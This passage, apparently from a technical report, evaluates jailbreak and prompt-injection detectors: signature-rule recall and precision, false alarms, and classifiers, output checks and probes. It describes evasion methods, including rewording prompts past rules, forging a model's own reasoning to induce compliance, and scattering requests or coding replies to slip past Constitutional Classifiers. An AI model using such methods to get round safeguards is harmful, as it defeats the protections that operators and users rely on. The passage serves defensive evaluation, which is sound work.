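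The same difficulty appears with AUROC, a common score for detectors. It is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless text, and it does not change when attacks become rarer. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879. The researchers set its threshold to catch 80 per cent of attacks. When attacks made up 2 per cent of cases, it raised about 12 false alarms for each attack it caught. If attacks made up 0.1 per cent, they estimated that 0.4 per cent of its alarms would be real. This detector looked for hijacked agents, but the same arithmetic applies to jailbreaks.

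### What a test on attacks leaves out

ATR's project page lists a precision of 100 per cent and a false-positive rate of zero for the 650 jailbreaks. Because the set contains only attacks, no rule could produce a false positive on it. A rule that flagged any text containing the letter "e" would also have 100 per cent precision, and probably 100 per cent recall.

A false-positive rate can't be calculated for a test set with no harmless texts, because that would mean dividing zero by zero. ATR acknowledges this but records the rate as zero. It also lists 100 per cent precision for two sets on which its recall was 0 per cent, meaning it made no correct matches.

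Adding harmless texts solves this only if they resemble what users send. In hunt mode, ATR's rules flagged 9 per cent of the larger sample, but their false-positive rate on a mixed set of 850 texts was 0.25 per cent. The published figures imply one false alarm among roughly 400 harmless texts.

At the company with 1,000 attacks per million prompts, a false-alarm rate of 0.25 per cent would give hunt mode a precision of about 28 per cent instead of 1.1 per cent. Both calculations use the same rules, mode and assumed recall, so the whole difference comes from the samples of harmless texts. The larger sample is more reliable, though a company that serves novelists might have a higher false-alarm rate than either sample.

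*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* draws a similar conclusion from its own tests. Several of its detectors flagged difficult harmless cases more often than ordinary ones, so precision depended as much on the choice of test cases as on the rarity of attacks.

### Detectors that react to single words

Researchers call it over-defence when a detector flags harmless text for containing words common in attacks. Signature rules are prone to this because they search for words. Trained classifiers are supposed to consider the meaning of the whole text, but they often make the same mistake.

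Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test for false alarms called NotInject. They ranked words by frequency in prompt injections and in ordinary prompts, and picked out those that ranked much higher in the injections. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise then removed words that had little to do with attacks. GPT-4o-mini used the remaining trigger words to write harmless sentences, which Li and Liu checked by hand. The set has 339 texts, split equally among those with one, two and three trigger words.

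In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether they can ignore a warning in their code. ProtectAIv2, a widely used open detector, gave heavy weight to the word "ignore" and classified the question as an attack.

Li and Liu reported the share of texts that each detector classified correctly. The first two columns below show these results as false-positive rates.

| Detector | Harmless texts with trigger words, flagged | Other harmless texts, flagged | Attacks caught |
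|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

PromptGuard caught nearly every attack but also flagged 336 of the 339 harmless texts with trigger words. LlamaGuard3 flagged only one of those texts but missed most of the attacks. Either detector could look excellent to someone who saw only one of its two results. These figures are for 2024 versions, not the companies' current products.

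InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own detector. To train it, they gave an early version every item in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so any word the detector flagged showed a bias. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing these words and retrained the detector from scratch. The share of NotInject texts it flagged fell from 35.7 to 12.7 per cent, and it caught slightly more attacks.

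That improvement may have come partly from training InjecGuard on sentences much like those in the test, NotInject. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the new training texts and the test, using the same instructions.

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained detectors on extra harmless texts that looked like attacks. False alarms nearly disappeared on specially constructed test prompts but remained common on harmless security-related prompts from public collections. Adding more of these training texts did not close the gap.

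One of Shire and Kim's detectors had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data (F1 combines precision and recall), but it flagged about a third of the harmless prompts from public collections. They tried every threshold for three types of detector, and trained the two neural ones five times each. No detector could keep F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10 per cent of these prompts. The prompts are deliberately difficult, and Shire and Kim warn against reading the results as false-positive rates for normal traffic.

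*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) tested the effect of adding a single trigger word to a harmless input. This raised refusals by 40 to 50 per cent, both in detectors and in models trained to resist attacks. Comparable words that are not typical of attacks had no such effect. Because the researchers changed only one word at a time, this is stronger evidence that the words themselves cause the false alarms.

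Newer detectors do better on NotInject, at least in the tests reported in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026). Granite had the most false alarms of the detectors the paper discusses, flagging 1.8 per cent of the texts with one trigger word and 10.6 per cent of those with three. ShieldGemma flagged none. But these are mostly general safety filters, which look for dangerous content instead of attempts to override instructions, so a word like "ignore" is less likely to trigger them. LlamaGuard3, an older filter of this kind, also did very well on NotInject but poorly on attacks.

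The trigger words in these studies come from prompt injections. None of the studies tests the language of hostile personas, such as expressions of contempt for mankind or claims of freedom from human rules. That language could cause more false alarms, since hatred of humanity is a standard theme of science fiction. A rule that requires several markers would avoid some of these false alarms.

A team could build a similar test for persona rules from villains' speeches, moderation requests, news reports and safety papers. *CAPTURE* (2025) offers a partial model, because it places NotInject's trigger words in harmless requests written for particular applications. Given Shire and Kim's results, the team should include texts by real writers as well as texts generated for the test. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) recommends measuring recall separately for each family of attacks, at a false-positive rate the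 system can sustain. If the team measured hostile personas as a separate family, it would notice if a detector caught copies of DAN but missed those personas.

The team would also have to decide what counts as a false alarm. Somebody might tell a model to play a human-hating AI and then ask it for a pancake recipe. That prompt has most of the parts of a jailbreak but contains no forbidden request. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) includes such cases in its benchmark, with 100 harmless requests wrapped in jailbreak techniques, including personas. A signature rule for hostile personas would flag the pancake prompt because the rule cannot judge the recipe request.

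### Blocking, warning and logging

The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens after a match. Shire and Kim point out that when a model wrongly refuses a request, the user can sometimes rephrase it or explain. But if a detector blocks the prompt first, the prompt never reaches the model.

A simple calculation shows when blocking is worthwhile. Let *H* be the harm from letting an attack through and *C* the cost of blocking a harmless prompt. Blocking every match does more good than harm if:

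*H* / *C* > false alarms / attacks caught

For the company with 1,000 attacks per million prompts, the right-hand side is about 92 in hunt mode and 4.8 in enforce mode, so blocking is justified only if an attack does at least that many times as much harm as a wrongly blocked prompt. If the model would have refused 90 per cent of the attacks anyway, blocking prevents only a tenth of the harm, and the thresholds rise to about 925 and 48. Current models are most likely to refuse old persona jailbreaks, which are also easy for signature rules to catch.

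More false alarms may be acceptable for an agent that can move money or delete files. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) notes that a fraud defence can reasonably raise more false alarms when it calls a customer back before a large transfer than when it blocks routine calls. Checking only high-value actions can also improve precision, because attacks may make up a larger share of those cases.

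Some detectors are too inaccurate for automatic blocking even when operators choose a strict threshold. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) compared several prompt-injection detectors, including a language model acting as a judge. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, they caught between 0.9 and 12.5 per cent of the attacks in a deliberately varied test set. At the company in the example, the best of these detectors would catch 125 attacks and block 9,990 harmless prompts.

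The ATR plugin for ADK, Google's toolkit for building agents, stops a run as soon as a rule matches. By default, it acts only on rules of high or critical severity so that harmless traffic can continue, but these rules are not necessarily the most accurate. The plugin matches patterns without calling a model, which suggests that it lacks the check on meaning that ATR uses in enforce mode.

False alarms affect some people much more than others. If they occurred at random, a user who sent 20 harmless prompts would have an 85 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in hunt mode and about a 5 per cent chance in enforce mode. But a novelist writing about a hostile machine might trigger the same rule with every chapter, while someone planning holidays never triggers it. An overall rate of 0.24 per cent could still make a writing tool useless for that novelist, who might then tone down the villain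 or move to another service.

Security researchers have a similar problem because they quote attacks in their work. CloneGuard, a scanner for AI agents, warns that security documentation and research files will trigger its detections, so it lets users approve a file after reviewing it. This works for a researcher with a few fixed documents, but less well for a novelist whose draft changes every day.

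A warning does less damage than a block, since the user can carry on. But it won't stop a determined attacker, and it may reveal which prompts the rule detects. At a precision of 1 per cent, about 99 of every 100 warnings would go to people who had done nothing wrong, and most of those people would soon ignore them.

Logging suits a broad, inaccurate rule best because it doesn't interrupt anybody. Even at 1.1 per cent precision, a logged prompt is about eleven times as likely to be an attack as a prompt picked at random. Analysts can look for users with repeated matches or compare the log with other evidence before they act. Splunk uses its sentiment search roughly this way, adding a risk score of 20 to the system involved without creating a finding for analysts.

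Logging can still harm people's privacy. Both of Splunk's Bedrock searches list the full prompt beside the identity of the account that sent it. The employee who asked for advice about an abusive partner would appear there with a high-risk label, and a colleague on the security team could read the message.

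## What rewording does to a rule's recall

The example rule for human-hating personas matches certain words when they occur close together, so an attacker who describes the same character in other words may get past it. This makes it hard to say what a rule's recall is. In ATR's own tests, the same rules caught nearly every text in some collections of attacks and none in others.

### Strings and meanings

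A signature rule flags every string (sequence of characters) in some set *R*. An attack is a purpose that many different strings can serve, and *A* is the set of all those strings. The rule misses every string in *A* but not in *R*, and raises a false alarm for every string in *R* but not in *A*.

Recall depends on which strings in *A* the rule covers as well as how many, because attackers send some strings far more often than others. The rule's writer controls only *R*. Adding strings to *R* can raise both recall and the false-positive rate but never lower either, and removing strings does the reverse. A pattern that matches any text has a recall of 100 per cent but flags every harmless message. A pattern that matches only an exact copy of one known jailbreak raises almost no false alarms, but it misses that jailbreak if someone changes a comma.

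The rule with three markers lies between these extremes, and its writer can move it toward either one by lengthening or shortening the word lists. The invented figures below compare reworded attacks with harmless stories about hostile robots, and assume that the three patterns match independently.

| Word lists | Each pattern's matches in reworded attacks | Attacks flagged | Each pattern's matches in robot stories | Stories flagged |
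|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60% | 22% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Medium | 80% | 51% | 30% | 2.7% |
| Long | 95% | 86% | 60% | 22% |

With short lists, the rule rarely flags a story but misses almost four in five reworded attacks. Longer lists catch most of the attacks but also flag more than a fifth of the stories, because science-fiction writers use the added words too. Some changes to the lists improve both rates, such as replacing a common word with a phrase typical of attacks. Once those changes have been made, raising recall also raises the number of false alarms.

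Agent Threat Rules' *Data, benchmarks, and honest limitations* states that rewording can bypass any regular-expression rule. This is true in practice of any rule narrow enough to be useful, though not of a pattern that matches every input.

Listing every attack up to a certain length is possible in theory but not in practice. Even a complete list would fail when the same string is an attack in one setting and harmless in another, such as a jailbreak quoted in a student's safety paper.

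Translating a prompt also rewords it, so each language needs its own patterns. ATR's limitations page describes all of its patterns as English-only, but this seems out of date, because the project's later coverage lists include attacks in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Some personas also have no explicit marker, such as when a prompt relies on a villain's name to suggest the character.

### ATR's results, collection by collection

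Agent Threat Rules (ATR) publishes a separate recall figure for each collection of test texts. The table shows ten of them, for version 3.5.0 on 16 June 2026 and for an earlier version on 23 May. ATR ran the tests itself. Two of the collections come from garak, NVIDIA's open-source program that sends known attacks to a model to see which work.

| Collection | Contents | Texts | Recall in May | Recall in June |
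|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak, in the wild | Jailbreaks that users posted online | 650 | 98.0% | 97.2% |
| garak, all families | Prompts from 23 families of attack | 3,475 | 38.5% | 38.3% |
| HackAPrompt | Entries in a prompt-hacking competition | 4,780 | 66.0% | 69.6% |
| PINT format | Prompt injections and harmless texts | 850 | 63.2% | 63.6% |
| PromptBench | Paraphrased attacks, according to ATR | 3,280 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
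| PromptInject | Paraphrased attacks, according to ATR | 1,080 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AdvBench | Bare harmful requests | 520 | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| HarmBench | Bare harmful requests | 400 | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| JailbreakBench | Bare harmful requests | 100 | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| hh-rlhf | Attempts to get harmful replies from an Anthropic model | 4,957 | 99.1% | 99.1% |

An average of these figures would mean very little, because the collections test different things.

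The two garak results differ so much partly because the larger collection includes attacks that ATR's patterns deliberately don't cover, such as encoded text and strange characters. If it also contains the 650 in-the-wild jailbreaks, the rules caught about 700 of the other 2,825 prompts, or roughly a quarter. The 97.2 per cent figure covers only the part of garak that suits the rules best. ATR publishes both figures and says it keeps them separate so that the lower one does not replace the one it advertises.

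AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench contain undisguised requests for dangerous help, which researchers use to test whether a model refuses. The requests include no persona for a rule to match and no ban on refusing. ATR calls its low recall on them expected, which seems fair because a rule that looks for text wrapped around a request should miss a request without any. These three results therefore don't measure the effect of paraphrase. In its broadest mode, ATR flagged about 9 per cent of a large sample of harmless texts, a higher rate than it managed on these harmful requests.

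The result on hh-rlhf counts against ATR's explanation. That collection comes from people Anthropic asked to provoke a model into harmful replies, and many of them simply asked for something harmful. If rules of this kind can't recognise bare requests, they should do badly here too, yet they caught 99.1 per cent.

The 99.1 per cent figure has several possible explanations. The writers may have developed rules from these texts, or the 4,957 samples may be a selection that favours the rules, since Anthropic's full collection is several times larger. The layout may also be responsible. Anthropic published the attempts as transcripts that label each speaker, and some prompt injections contain fake speaker labels, so a rule against fake labels could match nearly every transcript whatever its content. This would be easy to check by running the rules on the ordinary, helpful conversations that Anthropic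 released in the same layout. If the rules flagged those at a similar rate, the 99.1 per cent would reflect the labels. Until somebody runs that check, the figure is poor evidence that the rules recognise harmful requests.

### Two scores of zero

ATR explains its 0 per cent recall on PromptBench and PromptInject by describing both as academic collections of reworded attacks that regular expressions cannot match in principle. It records the result as a known gap, which is unusually candid for a security project, but its explanation doesn't fit the collections very well.

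PromptBench originally tested whether a model could still do ordinary tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, when the instructions contained typos, swapped words or irrelevant sentences. Most of these texts don't try to override anything, so an attack detector should not flag them. PromptInject contains attacks, but many bluntly order the model to ignore the earlier instructions and print a fixed sentence, in some cases a declaration of hatred for humans. These orders are closer to the standard wording than to a paraphrase.

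A score of exactly zero is strange. Rules that flag 9 per cent of harmless texts should flag at least a few of these 4,360 by accident, and about 390 if these texts resembled the harmless sample. They may be much shorter than the texts in that sample, which would give the rules less text to match, or ATR may have run these two tests differently from the others. Either way, the zeros are weak evidence that rewording defeats the rules completely.

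The PINT-format result is more informative because other organisations assembled the collection, which mixes prompt injections with harmless texts. The rules missed more than a third of the attacks in it. According to the project's documentation from May, reproduced on pkgstats, the remaining 30 per cent or so of missed attacks are "paraphrased/persona attacks" that need a language model to detect. The project therefore lists personas among the attacks its patterns tend to miss, yet advertises 97 per cent recall on a collection full of them, which is possible if those personas are old ones.

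Another scanner, which uses 240 regular-expression rules, has a similar problem. *Evaluation Results*, a page of its test figures, reports that 91.3 per cent of the scanner's alarms were correct (precision) but that it caught only 23.3 per cent of the attacks (recall). The page also warns that creative rewording can evade the patterns. The scanner and ATR were tested on different texts, so the figures can't show which set of rules is better.

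### Where the 97 per cent comes from

A recall of 97.2 per cent on the in-the-wild jailbreaks would be impressive if the rules' writers had never seen those prompts, but if they wrote the rules from them, the figure mostly measures how well the rules fit the examples they were based on.

In his Manifund funding application, Lin calls the collection `inthewild_jailbreak_llms` and says it has 666 prompts. The first version of the survey by Shen and colleagues also contained 666 jailbreaks, and its subtitle includes "in-the-wild jailbreak prompts". The two are almost certainly the same collection, although ATR's later tests use 650 prompts. If so, every prompt in the test dates from May 2023 or earlier and was public before Lin started the project in 2026.

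Several details suggest that the writers used garak's prompts. According to pkgstats, the project's version history lists new coverage of garak's attacks under version 2.2.0, alongside 97.1 per cent recall on garak. ATR's category for the DAN family includes "DanInTheWild", which is garak's name for a test built on these jailbreaks. When ATR retired a DAN rule in June, it described the rule as covering a garak variant.

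These details don't prove that anyone wrote the rules prompt by prompt. The 97.1 per cent figure also appears beside totals of 311, 330 and 419 rules, so it isn't clear which rules first achieved it. A measurement from just before the writers started working on garak's attacks would help a lot.

Without the retired rule, recall fell from 98.0 to 97.2 per cent, or from 637 prompts to 632. None of ATR's more than 600 other active rules matched those five prompts, as one would expect if each rule fits only a few nearly identical texts. But this is only one rule and five prompts, and other rules may be much broader. ATR's home page still advertised 98.0 per cent alongside the June total of 652 rules.

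The PINT-format results provide a better test of whether more rules bring wider coverage:

| Date | Rules | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 113 | 61.4% |
| May 2026 | 419 | 62.7% |
| June 2026 | 652 | 63.6% |

The April figure comes from *The Collapse of Trust* (ATR's own site gives 61.2 per cent for the same test). Between April and June, the project added 539 rules and recall rose by 2.2 percentage points, or about ten of the roughly 450 attacks in the test collection. Many of the new rules concern other threats, such as stolen passwords and malicious tools, and could not have helped. ATR also changed its label for the collection between May and June, so the comparison may not be exact. Even so, the number of rules is a poor guide to how many unfamiliar wordings they will catch.

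The way ATR makes rules may contribute to this. According to its home page, when a slower detector that judges meaning catches a new attack, the project turns the attack into a regular expression, so the next copy takes about 5 milliseconds to detect instead of 500. Each new rule must also pass a check for false alarms on harmless texts, according to Lin's application. The check is sensible, but it favours narrow patterns, because a rule broad enough to catch an attack's paraphrases is more likely to fail than one that matches only that attack.

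### Copies, near-copies and new prompts

Near-duplicates can inflate recall even when nobody has tuned the rules to the test. If 90 of the 100 jailbreaks in a collection are slight variations on DAN and the other ten are unrelated, a single good DAN pattern would score 90 per cent while recognising only one of eleven ideas. The prompts that Shen and colleagues collected contained many such families of near-copies. Hostile personas were not one of the large families they described, so a rule set could score 97 per cent on the collection while missing most human-hating personas.

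A fairer test would group the prompts by similarity and keep whole groups away from the people or programs writing the rules, because a random split would put near-copies of the same jailbreak on both sides. The tester could instead split the prompts by date, with rules written from prompts posted before a certain month and tested on later ones. This is closer to how the rules work in practice, since attackers can use prompts written after the rules were.

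Sampling error matters less. If the 650 prompts were a random sample of all jailbreaks, the true recall would probably lie within about 1.3 points of 97.2 per cent. But the prompts come from what people posted on certain websites three years before the test, and a margin of error doesn't account for that.

Remembering old prompts is still useful if attackers reuse them, as most of the experienced participants in the user study by Yu and colleagues did to some degree. Let *c* be the share of attacks that are close copies of known prompts. Overall recall is then:

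recall = *c* × (recall on copies) + (1 − *c*) × (recall on new wordings)

Suppose a rule set catches 97 per cent of copied prompts and 25 per cent of new wordings. If every attacker copies a prompt, recall is 97 per cent. If half of them do, it drops to 61 per cent, and if only one in ten does, to about 32 per cent. Such rules might work well for a school whose pupils paste jailbreaks from forums. They would be much less useful to a bank facing a few patient attackers, particularly because the rules are public and an attacker can test a prompt against them privately before sending it.

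*c* also changes over time. When a rule or model starts blocking a popular prompt, its users have a reason to alter it, as DAN's users did from the first weeks. In 2026, most people still pasting the original DAN may not know that it has stopped working. Rubinlake's *Garak Evaluar* similarly warns about testing models with garak's well-known DAN prompts.

### Rewording can weaken the attack

An attacker needs a prompt that both gets past the rule and works on the model. If the stock phrases help make a jailbreak effective, removing them to avoid detection also weakens the prompt.

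Suppose a company blocks every match. Let *r* be the rule's recall on some group of prompts, and *s* the attack success rate of the prompts that get through. The share of attempts that succeed is:

(1 − *r*) × *s*

Rewording a jailbreak can make it less effective against the model but more successful overall, if the rule was the main obstacle. In an invented example, a rule has a recall of 97 per cent on a known jailbreak, and the prompts it misses work on the model 40 per cent of the time, so about 1.2 per cent of attempts succeed. If rewording lowers recall to 25 per cent and the success rate against the model to 10 per cent, 7.5 per cent of attempts succeed, about six times as many as before. At that recall, the attacker would be worse off only if rewording lowered the success rate against the model below 1.6 per cent.

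In the AIM experiment by Yu and colleagues, removing words such as "immoral" almost halved the prompt's success. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports a much larger effect. The paper studies how a model identifies who wrote each part of the text it receives.

Chat software marks every passage with a role, such as the user, a tool or the model's own private reasoning. The model should treat its reasoning as conclusions it has already reached, and treat a web page as information without following any instructions in it. Ye and colleagues argue that models rely less on these markers than on how a passage sounds, so a model trusts text that sounds like its own reasoning as if it were. They call this mistake role confusion.

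To test this, the researchers used a language model to forge reasoning for each of 313 harmful requests. Each passage imitated the target model's own reasoning style and concluded that the request was allowed. The researchers placed it after the request in the user's message. They tested six OpenAI models, three of them from the GPT-5 family. Success rates were between 0 and 4 per cent with the bare requests or standard jailbreaks. With forged reasoning, they ranged from 17 to 52 per cent on the GPT-5 models and exceeded 80 per cent on the other three.

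The style of the forged passage affected its success far more than its argument did. Passages that gave absurd grounds, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60 per cent of the time, against 63 per cent for plausible grounds. The researchers then had a language model rephrase each passage to keep the argument but remove the words and sentence structures typical of the target model's reasoning. Average success fell from 61 to 10 per cent, and it fell in every model. The researchers' summary of the work adds that swapping one two-word phrase for a similar one cut success by 19 per cent.

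The researchers also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify each role from the model's internal state. They trained it on the same neutral web text under each role's marker, so it could learn only the effect of the markers. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening. For passages of real reasoning that were correctly marked, the probe gave an average probability of 85 per cent that they were reasoning. The average for those passages stayed at 85 per cent when the researchers marked the whole conversation as the user's words.

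*Steering Role Confusion*, a follow-up, points out that these experiments might show only a correlation, because a passage's style could change the model's sense of who is speaking and, separately, make it more obedient. The paper therefore tests the effect of pushing the model's internal state directly towards the pattern for a user's words, and finds that injected commands then succeed more often. This supports the idea that the confusion helps cause the attack's success.

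### How far this applies to hostile personas

The fall from 61 to 10 per cent concerns forged roles, and a hostile persona usually forges none. Its writer openly asks the model to play a character and doesn't disguise the request as the model's own thoughts. If the persona depends on the meaning of its description, a careful paraphrase could preserve nearly all of its effect. It may also depend partly on familiar phrases from stories about evil machines or discussions of jailbreaks in the model's training data. No comparable restyling experiment covers human-hating personas.

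The experiment also removed exactly the features that made the forgery convincing. An attacker trying to evade a signature rule needs to change only what the rule matches, and can leave the effective parts alone if the two don't overlap. Ten per cent is also an average over all the rephrased passages, while an attacker can discard failures and needs only one version that works. With a 10 per cent chance each time, 20 independent attempts would give an 88 per cent chance of at least one success, though attempts with similar prompts are not fully independent.

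Rewording might even make an old persona more effective. According to Ye and colleagues, a model can resist an injected command either by recognising that the text comes from a source with no authority or by recognising a familiar attack from its training. They call the second method "attack memorisation" and consider it brittle, because it fails when someone rewords the attack. This would explain why models that score almost perfectly on fixed sets of injections do badly against people who keep adapting their prompts.

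Something similar may apply to persona jailbreaks. OpenAI apparently added a safeguard to GPT-3.5 in 2023 that reacted to the text of known jailbreaks, so a reworded version might have escaped both the safeguard and any signature rule. In that case, the rule misses the same prompts as the safeguard and adds little protection where the company most needs it.

The role-confusion results are already becoming outdated. The tested models date from 2025, and Ye and colleagues say that leading commercial models now mostly resist forged reasoning. They suspect that these models still infer a passage's source from its style, but have learned to discount passages that don't sound like their own reasoning.

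A useful test of a persona rule would measure both whether reworded prompts evade the rule and whether they still work. The tester would reword known hostile-persona prompts, try each version on a current model, and calculate the rule's recall only on the versions that still obtain forbidden answers. Counting paraphrases that evade the rule but no longer work as misses could overstate how much rewording lowers recall, while testing only old prompts would not show the drop at all.

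### Rewording as a defence

If rewording can break an attack, a defender can reword prompts deliberately. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tried this in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). They had one language model paraphrase each prompt and passed only the paraphrase to the model they wanted to protect.

The paraphrasing defence mainly targeted a kind of jailbreak that had appeared that summer. In this attack, a program searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply and adds it to the end of a harmful request. The string looks like gibberish to a person and works only if every piece stays in place, so it usually fails once a paraphrase drops or scrambles it. The defence worked well on some of the models tested, but it also made answers to harmless prompts somewhat worse.

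A hostile persona should survive paraphrasing better than a string of gibberish, because it is written in ordinary sentences whose meaning a good paraphrase keeps. The model that receives the paraphrase would still be told to play an AI that despises people. Paraphrasing might soften the ban on refusing or drop the two-answer format, both of which seem to help persona jailbreaks, but this is a guess. The paraphrasing model might also follow the jailbreak instead of rewording it, or refuse to process it. Results from Ye and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing could help considerably against forged reasoning, although they restyled the passages to explain the attack and did not test this as a defence.

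Paraphrasing is not an obvious choice for everyday use, because it requires an extra call to a language model for each message and changes text that the user may need word for word, such as computer code, a contract or a page of a novel. A company that does use it should run its signature rules on the original message first, because paraphrasing may remove the stock phrases that the rules look for, just as an attacker's rewording can.

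## Detectors that judge meaning, internal state or output

An attacker who rewords a hostile-persona prompt usually keeps its meaning. If the new version still works, it also changes the model's behaviour in a similar way and produces a similar answer. A defender can therefore add detectors that examine the prompt's meaning, the model's internal state or the answer instead of the prompt's exact wording.

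| Addition | Input | Computation | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding check | The prompt and a sample attack | Compares their meanings | A similarity score | Flags stories and quotations on the same subject |
| Classifier or model judge | The prompt | Applies what it learned from labelled examples, or answers a question about the prompt | A probability or a verdict | Unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of text |
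| Output check | The reply, ideally with the prompt | Looks for forbidden content | Permission to continue, or a stop | Works only once the model has begun to answer |
| Internal-state monitor | Numbers inside the model | Compares them with a learned pattern | A score, or a correction to the model's state | Requires access to the model's internals |

The available tests cover jailbreaks in general, personas of many kinds or attacks on AI agents. None gives separate results for human-hating characters.

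### Similarity of meaning

Software usually compares two embeddings, or vectors of numbers that represent meaning, by their cosine similarity:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

The top line multiplies each number in **a** by the matching number in **b** and adds the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two vectors, and dividing by it means that only their directions affect the score. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but for the two-number vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top line is 24 and each length is 5, so the score is 24/25, or 0.96. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common.

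In NOVA, each sample sentence comes with a threshold, the minimum similarity for a match, which the template from Nova-Hunting sets at 0.6. Suppose a company's sample sentence describes an AI that despises people and answers without limits. With invented scores, the threshold would have these effects:

| Text | Similarity | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreak | 0.88 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
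| Student's request to summarise a quoted jailbreak | 0.81 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Reworded jailbreak | 0.74 | Flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Novelist's villain | 0.67 | Flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| Request for a guide to Lisbon | 0.12 | Not flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |

A threshold of 0.7 looks best here, but no threshold flags the reworded jailbreak without also flagging the student's text, because the student's text is more similar to the sample than the jailbreak is. The embedding mostly captures what a text is about and captures little of what the user wants done with it. This problem is probably common with personas, because most of the jailbreaks Shen and colleagues collected were close in meaning to harmless role play.

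A threshold that works for one embedding model may be far too strict or too loose for another, so the company would have to choose its own using real prompts. A single vector for a long document may barely reflect a short persona description inside it. The company could compare each passage separately, but each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Classifiers and model judges

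A classifier learns from thousands of labelled texts, which can include harmless ones that resemble attacks, so it can learn distinctions that a single sample sentence can't express. It normally outputs a probability, and the operator again chooses a threshold.

A model judge is a general language model that answers a question about the prompt. In NOVA's template, the question is whether the prompt is an attempt to bypass safety, and the threshold is 0.7. A good judge could tell the student's request for a summary from an instruction to play the character. But a judge is slower than pattern matching, and it may follow instructions in the prompt instead of assessing them. The wording of the question also matters, because if the company asked whether a prompt contained a hostile AI, a correct answer would flag the novelist's prompt.

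Anthropic's classifiers start from a written list of harmful and permissible kinds of content, which the company calls a constitution. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the developers use this list to generate training examples, then vary the examples and add many harmless texts to reduce false alarms. If a new threat appears, they can change the list and generate new data.

The original system had one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes its successor, reports that the original increased computation by 23 per cent and refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic. That refusal rate was high enough to make the system awkward to deploy.

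Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers only on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers judge whether the exchange contains such information, regardless of the character's attitude. A hostile persona should trigger them if it gives instructions for a nerve agent, but not if it insults the user or writes malware. A novelist can therefore write a hostile villain without triggering them, but they also miss a good deal of behaviour that other rules forbid.

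### Checking the answer

An output check examines what the model writes, however the prompt is worded, so it can stop a reply containing forbidden content even when the attacker has invented a new hostile persona. Unlike counting refusals, a check for dangerous information also has the advantage of letting a reply through if the character only insults the user or provides the pancake recipe he asked for.

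Attackers can disguise both the request and the reply. Cunningham and colleagues found that some had scattered a request through a long, harmless-looking text, so the prompt classifier did not detect it. Others had asked for replies in coded language that the output classifier could not interpret without the prompt.

Such disguises make the model less useful to the attacker. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2 per cent normally, but only 49 and 32.3 per cent under two attacks that combined scattered requests with disguised answers. The gap between the two attacks is worrying because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that lowers the model's performance even less.

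Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which assesses the prompt and then checks the reply in small batches as the model writes it, using the prompt as context. A phrase that looks innocent alone may be recognisable as code when read alongside the request for it. The exchange classifier needed about 50 per cent more computing than the older pair of classifiers.

To reduce compute, the team put a smaller classifier in front, which examined all traffic and passed about 10 per cent of it to a larger classifier. The smaller one could be oversensitive because its alarms led to another check instead of a refusal. Together with newer models and engineering improvements, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier alone.

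An AI agent's output includes actions such as running commands. CloneGuard, the scanner for AI agents, has rules for detecting suspicious sequences of actions. Its developers tested these rules on 208,127 real coding sessions. According to *Evaluation Results*, the three rules strict enough to block actions raised six false alarms between them. A fourth rule, which only gives advice, flagged 32,887 sessions, nearly 16 per cent. These figures show how rarely the strict rules interrupt normal work, but not how many attacks they catch.

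### Reading the model's internal state

The final system from Cunningham and colleagues replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple calculation on the protected model's internal state. In its basic form, the probe computes:

p(harmful) = σ(**w** · **h** + b)

Here **h** is the internal state at one point in the text. Training sets the weights **w** and the constant b, and the function σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The model has to compute **h** anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The team estimated that a probe on Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

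Each harmful exchange is labelled as a whole, even if its first half is harmless. The team therefore weighted the training towards the parts where the probe's scores for harm were highest. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger the probe.

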